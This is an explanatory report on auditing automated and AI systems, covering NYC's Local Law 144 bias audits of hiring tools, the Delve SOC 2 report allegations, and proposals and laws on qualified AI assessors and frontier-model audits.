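The law took effect in July 2023, after the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote detailed rules. It covers software based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. According to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), software meets the "substantially assists or replaces" test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

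Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses the software. An employer that gives a program's CV ranking 40% of the weight, and the interview and references 30% each, needs an audit. Another employer using the same program doesn't need one if it gives the interview 40% and the ranking 30%. Wright, Muenster and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024) that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and that job seekers have no formal way to challenge the decision.

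A covered employer must hire an independent auditor, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Applicants can ask for a different form of assessment, but the employer only has to offer one if another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The software's makers have no duties under the law, although most employers rent their tools from them.

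An independent auditor is one with no financial stake in the employer or in the result of the audit. The law does not require the auditor to have a degree, a licence or any experience with statistics or hiring.

### The impact ratio

For a tool that accepts or rejects applicants, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one:

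impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group.

If the tool selects 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Some tools score applicants instead of accepting or rejecting them. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

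American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. Federal and city laws against discrimination still apply.

### What a ratio of 1.0 leaves open

A tool that picked applicants at random would have an impact ratio of about 1.0 if enough people applied. (With 100 applicants in each group and half of them selected, chance alone would push the ratio below 0.8 about one time in nine.) The audit therefore does not measure whether the tool can recognise people who would do the job well, which is the first thing a specialist in personnel selection would ask.

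Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and that 50 in each group are able to do it.

| Invented tool | Men selected | Of whom able | Women selected | Of whom able | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks everyone at random | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 1.0 |
| Recognises ability in both groups | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Recognises ability only in men | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 1.0 |

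The third tool is unfair to the 25 able women it rejects, and it will also make the women who are hired seem worse at the job than the men. The published audit would be identical for all three tools.

A low ratio is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the tool predicts job performance. A lifting test for warehouse staff may select far fewer women than men and still measure something the job requires. Under federal law, an employer with a ratio below 0.8 needs to further justify its selection method, most obviously with evidence that the tool predicts job performance. The city does not require that evidence in its audit.

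For tools that give scores, the use of the median can also hide a disparity at the cut-off an employer actually uses. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, of whom 15 are men and 5 are women. The audit reports a ratio of 1.0, but the ratio at the interview cut-off is 0.05/0.15 = 0.33.

### Employers with no published audit

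Wright and colleagues studied how many employers had published an audit by the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect. They trained 155 students at Cornell University to search as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on job sites. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice about the tool. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

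The true share among employers of this kind may be even lower, because the researchers drew their sample from a list to which they had added employers already known to have published audits. But the students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer that has not published an audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law does not cover its software, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

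The audits that the students found looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers have a reason to publish selectively. A low ratio on a public website could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant sue the company. The fine for publishing nothing is at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and it applies only if the city acts. Several auditors told the researchers' colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in the area took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

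### How the auditors work

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. They found little agreement on what an auditor was. Some interviewees calculated the ratios and wrote the report, while others prepared companies for an audit, advised them on reducing bias or certified that somebody else had done the audit properly. Many had worked for the client before. Some employers had early audits done by another of their own departments, which they regarded as independent.

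The interviewees cited different qualifications, including expertise in social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. Of these, an occupational psychologist would be the most likely to ask whether a tool predicts performance, and a statistician would be the most likely to notice a biased sample. The law treats people with any of these backgrounds, or none of them, the same way.

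Auditors had more trouble getting data than doing the arithmetic. The employer has to commission the audit, but the software company often holds the records, and some software companies refused to release them or relied on confidentiality agreements. Employers also often lacked information on applicants' race and sex. The city's rules forbid auditors to guess it, but interviewees said some auditors still inferred it from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the American population is about half male and half female.

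A dishonest auditor could also skew the results by choosing which data to use. One interviewee said of a client's records that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but insisted that they would never do so. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the law lets an auditor exclude certain periods from the data as long as the report discloses this. The law also does not specify how the auditor gets access to the software or how to interpret the evidence.

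The researchers invited 42 people, and these accounts come only from those who agreed to talk, so they cannot show how common each practice is. Some of the researchers had taken part in the public debate over the rules. Still, the auditors had little to gain from describing the weaknesses of a service that many of them sold.

### Inside 116 published audits

In a later study, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits by 11 auditors, published in 44 reports. Two of the six researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group that has criticised the law.

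In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is a share of audits, so it isn't directly comparable with the Cornell study's nine low ratios out of 386. An audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%. The later collection was also much larger.

Most audits used records of real applicants, but 16% of the reports used "test data", which the rules allow when there are too few real records. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the resulting ratio did not measure how the tool treats people. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

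Real data had gaps too. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If *s* people from a group of *n* known applicants were selected, and *x* further applicants are of unknown race or sex, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

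in the extreme case where all the unknown applicants belong to that group. Suppose again that the tool selected 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, but that there were also 50 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 (27%) to 90/150 (60%). With the men's rate held at 60%, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.44 to 1.0.

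On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones. Both percentages show that some published ratios are too uncertain to rule out a true value below 0.8, but neither estimates how many tools discriminate.

Readers may also learn little about an employer from its audit. The rules allow auditors to pool data from several companies that use the same tool, even if those companies set different cut-off scores. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had all posted reports on tools made by HireVue, with results that appeared to come from the same analysis. Readers could not tell how many of the applicants had applied to each company.

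Besides reporting figures, one auditor declared that tools had "passed", including in audits where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor declared a failure. The tools may have been good, or employers may have kept bad results to themselves, as they were free to do.

### The state's check on the city

DCWP at first relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It testified to the city council that it was taking an "education-first approach" and had not received a significant number of complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review that called the agency's first two years of enforcement ineffective.

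DCWP received few complaints, partly because some never reached it. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general hotline, and 75% did not get through to DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

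DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. All 32 came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the problems occurred at companies that had made at least some effort to comply.

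The city's Office of Technology and Innovation was available to provide technical expertise, but DCWP did not consult it when deciding whether a company had broken the law. DCWP also did not use its own enforcement workbook, which sets out a formal procedure for these reviews. The Comptroller blamed the inadequate reviews on this failure to follow procedure.

The finding supports using experts, but less strongly than the difference between one and 17 violations suggests. DCWP used neither the experts nor the checklist, so nobody can tell which would have caught more. A careful reader with no technical training could spot a missing summary or an auditor's obvious conflict of interest, but judging the data and methods takes more knowledge. The 17 violations are also only potential, and DCWP would not commit to investigating all of them, though it said it might look at some.

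DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources, but it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software in its investigations. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. This leaves a large gap in enforcement, because applicants who do not know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain.

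The city has since taken a tougher approach in general. DCWP (2026) told the council that it had begun the year with a "compliance blitz" of notices reminding various industries of their legal duties. In the autumn its commissioner, Samuel Levine, set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. These steps could lead to better reviews of bias audits, but the city will not find faulty calculations just by sending notices or setting out a strategy. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the Comptroller's report as evidence of significant gaps in enforcement.

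### The case for a narrow metric

Several auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought a mandatory, standard metric was important, although one added that it must suit its purpose. Calculating the impact ratio requires only a few counts and no access to the software's code. It is simple enough that the audit firm Eticas automated the city's tests, as Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). A job seeker, a journalist or a rival company can repeat the calculation. If every audit uses the same formula, anyone can compare tools.

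A fixed formula also limits how far an auditor can go to please a client. Fairness can be measured in many ways, and an auditor free to choose among them could look for the one that makes the tool seem best. A broad expert judgment would be harder for the city to check than a ratio. Rules for a more ambitious audit would also be hard to write. IAPP's *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144* calls specifying an audit's definitions, standards and outputs "a herculean task".

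Wright and colleagues think the law's most likely benefit is that employers have to measure what their hiring tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply. This helped applicants only if the people who replaced the software were fairer, and the law does not require audits of human recruiters. One auditor saw the law as a first attempt that would probably be flawed but would make later ones better.

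The argument from comparability is the weakest in practice. An impact ratio divides a group's rate by the rate of the highest-scoring group, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison group. Different time periods, pooled data and missing applicants also make audits harder to compare. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file audits with the enforcement agency in a standard format, and that the agency publish them all in one place. This would preserve most of the advantages of a metric that is inexpensive to calculate, and make it much harder to withdraw a bad result unnoticed.

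Testing whether a tool predicts job performance would cost more. An employer can normally observe how the people it hired perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed, and a company that hires ten people a year would need a long time to collect a useful sample. The software company could run such a study more easily because it can combine the records of many employers, but Local Law 144 does not require it to do so.

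## The disputed security certificates of Delve's customers

The reports that software companies use to show that they protect data consist mostly of an auditor's written conclusions. Readers can't recalculate these as they can the ratios in a New York bias audit, so they have to trust that the auditor did the tests. In March 2026 an anonymous group alleged that Delve, an American start-up whose customers included many AI companies, had been writing the conclusions itself and that a few audit firms had signed them.

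American business customers usually ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on whether the supplier's controls protect its clients' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the standards for these reports. AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explains in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 is an attestation and not a certification, that state law reserves it for licensed accountants, and that it gives the same level of assurance as a financial statement audit. A Type II report covers how the controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is ISO's management-system standard for information security. Compliance-automation firms such as Delve sell software that helps a company collect the evidence for SOC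 2 and ISO 27001, usually with template policies and forms.

### The leaked drafts

In late December 2025, someone emailed several hundred Delve customers to say that anyone could open a Delve spreadsheet containing links to their audit reports. People at several of these companies shared what they knew with each other and published the result on 19 March 2026, according to a timeline from Infinity Compliance. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accuses the start-up of giving customers ready-made evidence, generating the auditors' conclusions and relying on firms that sign without checking. DeepDelver estimates that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months went through one of two firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO 27001.

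The group analysed 575 files that the spreadsheet linked to. Of these, 494 were draft SOC 2 reports, including 259 Type II reports. The other 81 were ISO 27001 forms, not certificates, and the counts below exclude them. The group also collected 322 "trust pages", the public web pages where Delve's customers list their security measures.

| What the documents had in common | How many had it |
|---|---|
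| A sentence saying that security software automatically scans the company's devices | 493 of 494 SOC 2 drafts |
| An ungrammatical sentence about the company's security policies | 492 of 494 SOC 2 drafts |
| The same four controls that the auditor "could not" test, with the same explanations | 259 of 259 Type II drafts |
| The same list of 51 controls | 321 of 322 trust pages |

The drafts' explanations for not testing four controls are the most revealing. According to the drafts, none of the 259 companies had a security incident, a significant change in key staff or a departing customer during the period, so the auditor had nothing to test for three of them. The fourth control was cyber insurance, which an auditor could check by reading the policy, but the drafts say it could not be tested because no cyber incident had occurred. The same word is also missing from two of the four explanations.

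A young company with few customers may well lose none of them in three months. But if each of the 259 companies independently had a 90% chance of losing none, the chance that all of them lost none would be 0.9²⁵⁹, or about one in 700 billion. Even if each had a 99% chance, the combined chance would be only about 7%.

Some drafts also contained the auditor's verdict, tests and results before the customer had supplied a signature or a company description. One was for a company called "sdf", apparently a test entry typed at random. Another had one audit firm's cover and a different firm's licence number.

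This is strong evidence that somebody wrote conclusions in advance, but weaker evidence about what the auditors did next. An auditor could receive a pre-written draft, test the controls properly and correct the text. DeepDelver shows draft and final reports side by side for only two companies. In both cases the only change was the auditor's digital signature, and DeepDelver asserts that the same is true of the rest.

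The group's other evidence comes from one member's company. The company's final report stated that the auditor had examined a sample of new contractors, checked daily backups and seen proof of regular board meetings. The company had no contractors, made no daily backups and held no board meetings, though it had accepted Delve's template minutes for one. It spent about four hours, plus two hours per employee, getting through SOC 2, and more than 200 hours doing the same work properly afterwards. The account is anonymous and comes from an unhappy customer, and one company's experience cannot show how common such reports were.

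The customer was also partly responsible. By its own account, it adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. When Delve's software later described nonexistent security measures to a prospective client, the customer said nothing.

### Delve's answer

Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company does not issue compliance reports. According to the response, Delve's software shows the evidence to auditors and gives the customer a draft report to edit, and licensed auditors then independently test the controls and issue the final report. The response adds that customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network of accredited firms, which other compliance platforms also use.

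Delve attributes the similar wording to the standards. Most platforms let clients adopt a fixed set of controls, and Delve says it uses templates that auditors provide and does not prescribe the final report. It denies that the pre-filled board minutes, policies and forms are fake evidence, describing them as starting points that customers have to review and change. It also says it supports more than 120 automated integrations and subservices, whereas DeepDelver counted only 14 that connected to another system.

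In another statement, Delve offered every customer a free repeat audit and a free penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a system. It also promised to label its templates more clearly.

Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, went further in a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He apologised to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and halting any automation that interacted with audits. He did not admit to fabricating anything, and blamed the affair on an attacker who he said had bought Delve's service under false pretences, copied internal data and mixed invented claims with screenshots taken out of context.

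In December, Kaushik had told customers that human error made the spreadsheet public, according to an email that DeepDelver reproduces. Both explanations could be true, since a paying customer can copy a document that somebody left public. How the files got out has little bearing on whether they are genuine, and in the same email Kaushik confirmed that the spreadsheet linked to draft audit reports.

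Common standards can explain why hundreds of reports list the same controls, but not why every Type II draft gave the same results for the same four tests. If auditors provided the templates, as Delve says, they may have supplied these conclusions too. That would shift much of the blame from Delve to the audit firms, but it would not make the reports any more reliable.

### The accounting profession's response

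No court, regulator or accreditation body appears to have publicly ruled yet on whether Delve or its auditors broke any rules. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that customers including Lovable and Wispr Flow announced that they were moving to rival platforms. These decisions show a loss of confidence in Delve, but they do not establish what happened.

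The AICPA has so far addressed the wider problem. Pearlman's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* describes an AICPA notice about allegations against an unnamed compliance vendor. In it, the AICPA promised to act against members if the auditors involved turned out to have broken professional standards, lacked a licence or failed to enrol in peer review, in which outside accountants check a firm's work.

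On 1 February 2026, more than six weeks before DeepDelver's post, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported auditors' fears that high-volume SOC work would damage quality and objectivity. In April, the Journal's *SOC engagements* listed business arrangements that threaten an auditor's independence. For instance, an auditor may depend on one software vendor for most of its clients, or the vendor may sell the audit as part of a package, set the fee and impose a deadline.

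The prices DeepDelver reported suggest how such arrangements can affect the work. Delve first asked the company for $15,000, then settled for $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a penetration test. A director of Gradient offered both audits for less than $2,000. Pollution audits in Gujarat had also sold for less than an honest audit cost.

Peer review was poorly suited to catching identical reports. Firms undergo review only every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), and Pearlman says a new firm's first review is normally due 18 months after it enrols. Until then, the firm can truthfully advertise that it is enrolled even though nobody has checked its work. A reviewer who then opens only one SOC 2 file may find a complete, orderly report and miss the copying, which shows only when someone compares two files.

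The AICPA changed its guidance to peer reviewers in May 2026. If a firm finishes its audits implausibly fast or shows other signs of risk, the reviewer may now select several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, and compare them. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* states that engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards. A reviewer therefore does not have to prove who wrote the text. If Accorp's final reports matched the leaked drafts, they would probably fail to meet those standards even if Delve's account of its own role is correct.

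### Breaches at companies linked to Delve

LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to different language models, left Delve for its competitor Vanta after a malware incident, according to *Delve Technologies*, a company profile on the jobs site Simplify. Honest certification would probably not have prevented the incident by itself, because SOC 2 and ISO 27001 auditors sample evidence of how a company worked in the past and do not inspect each new version of its software for malicious code. A demanding audit might have lowered the risk by leading the company to tighten its controls over suppliers or passwords. But the incident counts against the certificate only if the malware got in through a control that the auditor had wrongly described as working.

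The allegations about Mercor, which supplies data to AI developers, concern more basic protections. A plaintiff in a class action filed in California on 1 April 2026 claims that Mercor had no multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and did not encrypt sensitive data. *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, blames the breach on Mercor's trust in Delve and treats the unproven fraud allegations as fact.

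If the plaintiff is right about the missing protections, an honest auditor would very likely have noticed, because the login settings show whether multifactor authentication is on. Mercor would then have had to switch it on or show its customers a report that mentioned the gap. Whether multifactor authentication would have stopped the intruders depends on how they got in.

A few breaches cannot show that Delve's customers were less secure than other companies. Delve says it has more than 1,700 customers. If 1% of similar companies suffer a serious incident each year, about 17 of Delve's customers would have one even if every report were honest. A fair test would compare the breach rate of Delve's customers with that of companies of similar size and type that used other platforms and auditors.

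### Who could have noticed

Fabrication is different from honest box-ticking, but both can produce the same documents. Suppose two start-ups submit the same template minutes for a board meeting, but only one held the meeting, and its directors went through the agenda without learning anything. That company has a weak procedure, while the other has made a false statement. An auditor who reads only the minutes will pass both.

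If a report's conclusion exists before the evidence, careful and careless companies pass equally often, so the report doesn't change the odds that a company is safe. It doesn't make the company unsafe, either. Scape, one of Delve's customers, insists in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls exist and operate independently of Delve.

| Who | What would have exposed a false claim | Knowledge needed |
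|---|---|---|
| Customer | Remembering whether the meeting, test or backup took place | None |
| Auditor | Interviewing a supposed participant, or looking at the live backup settings | Ordinary audit skills and some IT |
| Peer reviewer or accreditation body | Comparing several clients' files | Little beyond careful reading |
| Buyer | Asking for the penetration test report, or comparing two suppliers' reports | Basic security knowledge |

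The customer could have objected first, but it wanted the report. An auditor could have checked the supposed sample just by asking for the contractors' names. If DeepDelver's account is accurate, the auditor either did not look or was unwilling to report what it saw, and better technical training would not have fixed that.

Lovable's report shows that even an auditor who does real work can miss false claims. A different firm, Prescient, wrote the report, and its tests and conclusions were specific to Lovable. But according to DeepDelver, the description of Lovable's security and the list of controls came from Delve's templates, and the description included protections that were not on the list. Prescient tested only what was on the list, much as PwC tested Facebook's own assertions about its privacy programme. DeepDelver believes Delve's material misled Prescient. Prescient also received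 the same template board minutes as other auditors, and could have spotted the template by comparing minutes from its own clients who used Delve.

A SOC 2 report can cover up to five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. DeepDelver says that in every Type II report from Accorp, the audited company claimed all five in its signed statement, although the tests covered only security. A reader who knew what tests the other four require would have seen from a single report that they were missing.

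For ISO 27001, an accreditation body assessing the certification body could have compared client files as a peer reviewer would. But accreditation bodies assess only certification bodies that seek accreditation, and Inc. reports an allegation that some of the firms had no accreditation.

Buyers had the strongest reason to check the SOC 2 reports. Some of the large companies that DeepDelver's employer was selling to never read its report, but others asked for the supporting documents, such as the penetration test. The employer had none to show, and it lost several deals during prolonged security reviews. The buyers who asked for documents had in effect carried out a back-check, without any special access or knowledge of AI.

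A small random check will probably find a false claim when many of the claims are false. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from a security research firm, recommends that companies pick five to ten of their own published controls at random and check that current evidence exists. A buyer could ask to watch a supplier do this. DeepDelver says that more than half of the measures on its company's trust page did not exist. If 26 of the 51 measures were false, a random check of five would find at least one of them 98% of the time. If only five were false, a check of five would find at least one 42% of the time, and a check of ten would do so 68% of the time.

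Buyers can also check the auditor. *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026), a guide by the audit firm Plante Moran, points to an AICPA database that shows each firm's peer-review status and the date of its latest review. The date is more informative than a status of "enrolled", but even a recent review may have missed identical reports if the reviewer opened only one file. The guide also suggests asking whether the auditor has a relationship with the software vendor.

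### The argument for more automation

Many in the industry think the remedy is better automation. Daniele Catteddu is chief technology officer of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that runs its own assurance scheme. His *Beyond Badge-Selling* (Catteddu, 2026) responded in January to earlier reports of possible certificate fraud, without naming a company. He argues that companies take shortcuts because honest compliance is too expensive, with annual audits costing tens of thousands of dollars and the same controls documented again for each standard. Software that reads evidence directly from a company's systems would make honest compliance cheaper and faking it harder.

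He also wants the evidence in a form that auditors and customers can check with their own software. He proposes several levels of assurance, from self-assessment through an automated check and a human assessor to continuous auditing. The Alliance sells this kind of assurance, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But DeepDelver's complaints partly support him. The group says most of Delve's integrations were forms to which employees attached screenshots. A screenshot of a laptop's settings doesn't show whose laptop it is or whether the owner changed the settings an hour later. Software with access to the laptop could check the settings every day and record the result.

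Pawlicki likewise welcomes tools that organise evidence or help accountants work faster, but objects to vendors that automate the whole service and promise a clean opinion. Even with daily readings, someone would still need to check that the software covers every laptop and that nobody can edit the results. If the audited company pays for the software and controls its settings, the auditor has to test the software as well.

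Automated evidence is most useful for facts a computer can read, such as whether a disk is encrypted or a backup ran last night. It is much less useful for judging an AI impact assessment. Delve's platform did not cover ISO/IEC 42001, according to DeepDelver, and the company referred customers who wanted that certificate to outside consultants who did the work by hand.

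## Proposals to require qualified assessors

An auditor with ordinary skills would have found the false claims that Delve's former customer describes, but finding the fault in the American hospital algorithm took knowledge of health care. Several governments and researchers now want rules on who may assess AI, partly to catch faults like the algorithm's. Their proposals differ on what an assessor must know, who decides whether the assessor knows it, and what happens after a bad assessment.

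### A profession for AI assurance

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts about turning AI assurance into a profession. AI assurance means measuring and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, and includes audits and impact assessments. The interviewees wanted assessors to have technical knowledge, especially of data science and statistics, as well as legal knowledge and risk management experience. They thought one person was unlikely to have deep expertise in all of these, and preferred a team of specialists to a generalist who knew a little of each.

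Groves and colleagues recommend certifying individual professionals in modular tracks, so that someone who assesses banking software could prove different skills from someone who assesses social media. They leave open who should award these certificates, which the interviewees disagreed about, and don't specify what should happen to a certified person who does poor work.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* takes a similar approach. The government considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025). The law firm Wiggin (2025) reports that it decided the market was too new for general certification requirements for assurance firms, and chose to start with the people who work in them. *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance*, from BCS,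 Britain's chartered institute for IT, says that a consortium would spend its first year on a code of ethics and a skills framework, as a step towards professional certification. BCS now leads this work, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. AI auditors in Britain do not yet have a protected title, and nobody can lose the right to practise.

It makes sense to agree on the skills before examining people in them, but agreement may take a while. Groves and colleagues found that their interviewees shared a general idea of what assurance was for but described such different methods that no coherent set of activities emerged.

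Private credentials already exist. ISACA, an international association of IT auditors, offers one in AI audit to people who hold an audit qualification. Such a credential can show that somebody has studied how AI systems work and how to audit them, but not that they know hospitals or hiring. Someone who loses the credential can usually go on selling audits.

### Outside assessors under the EU's AI Act

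The European Union's AI Act makes assessor competence a legal requirement. Outside assessors of high-risk systems, called notified bodies, must permanently employ enough people with knowledge and experience of the relevant types of AI, of data, and of the Act's requirements. They may not advise the developers they assess. A national authority decides whether a body qualifies and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of years of experience, so that is left to the authority.

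Notified bodies have more power to examine an AI system than ISO/IEC 42001 auditors do. They can access the training and test data, and they must run their own tests if the developer's don't satisfy them.

However, few of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk need a notified body. In seven of the eight areas listed, including education, employment and law enforcement, the developer assesses its own system. Hiring software, which needs an outside audit in New York City, doesn't need one in the EU. The eighth area is biometrics, such as recognising faces or emotions, and even there a developer that follows the EU's harmonised standards can assess its own system. AI in products such as medical devices counts as high-risk only if other EU law already requires an outside assessment of the product, so an outside body always reviews it.

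The rules for notified bodies have applied since August 2025. Developers originally had to meet the high-risk requirements by August 2026 for the listed uses and by August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. The competence rules have therefore hardly been tested on AI yet.

### Audits of frontier developers

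*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. It proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify the safety and security claims of the companies with the most capable models. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and look for four types of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

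An audit report would state one of four AI Assurance Levels, which tell the reader how far to trust its conclusions.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company, mostly about particular systems | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
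| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels would have made PwC's reports on Facebook easier to interpret. A reader who saw "AAL-1" would have known that the conclusion depended largely on what Facebook had told its assessor.

Brundage and colleagues call for auditing organisations to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. One that lacks some of it could hire subcontractors or join a consortium. An accreditation programme would award certificates at different tiers, with endorsements for specialties. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, would supervise the programme and could revoke accreditation. Auditors could also set their own criteria instead of only checking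 against the company's, which addresses the main weakness of the Facebook assessments.

The proposal is less definite about how auditors should be paid. Brundage and colleagues want companies to disclose their financial ties to auditors, and want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay, but don't include a specific one in their main recommendations.

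### State laws on AI auditors

Illinois and Virginia have started with different parts of such a system. Illinois now requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigned for these laws, describes Illinois's rules on auditors' access and on publishing results but mentions none on auditors' qualifications. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license auditors and may consider a bill in early 2027.

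California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, will allow only people on a state register to conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the term means an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A digest of the bill from the news organisation CalMatters says that members of the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors.

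The other law, SB 813, creates a category of independent verification organisations. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, promised that these organisations would need "appropriate expertise", credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. But a state agency still has to write those requirements. An earlier draft also relied on the agency to recognise "demonstrated expertise", according to a California Assembly analysis.

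Developers in California don't have to hire one of these qualified organisations. BSA, a software trade group that opposed the bill, noted that amendments in August had made this clear and had also removed plans for the state to develop safety standards. A Californian company that wants a cheaper opinion could also buy a service outside the definition of a covered audit, such as a general safety evaluation. Illinois, by contrast, requires developers to have an audit.

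### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company first sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks the controls, an external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees the whole process. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding.

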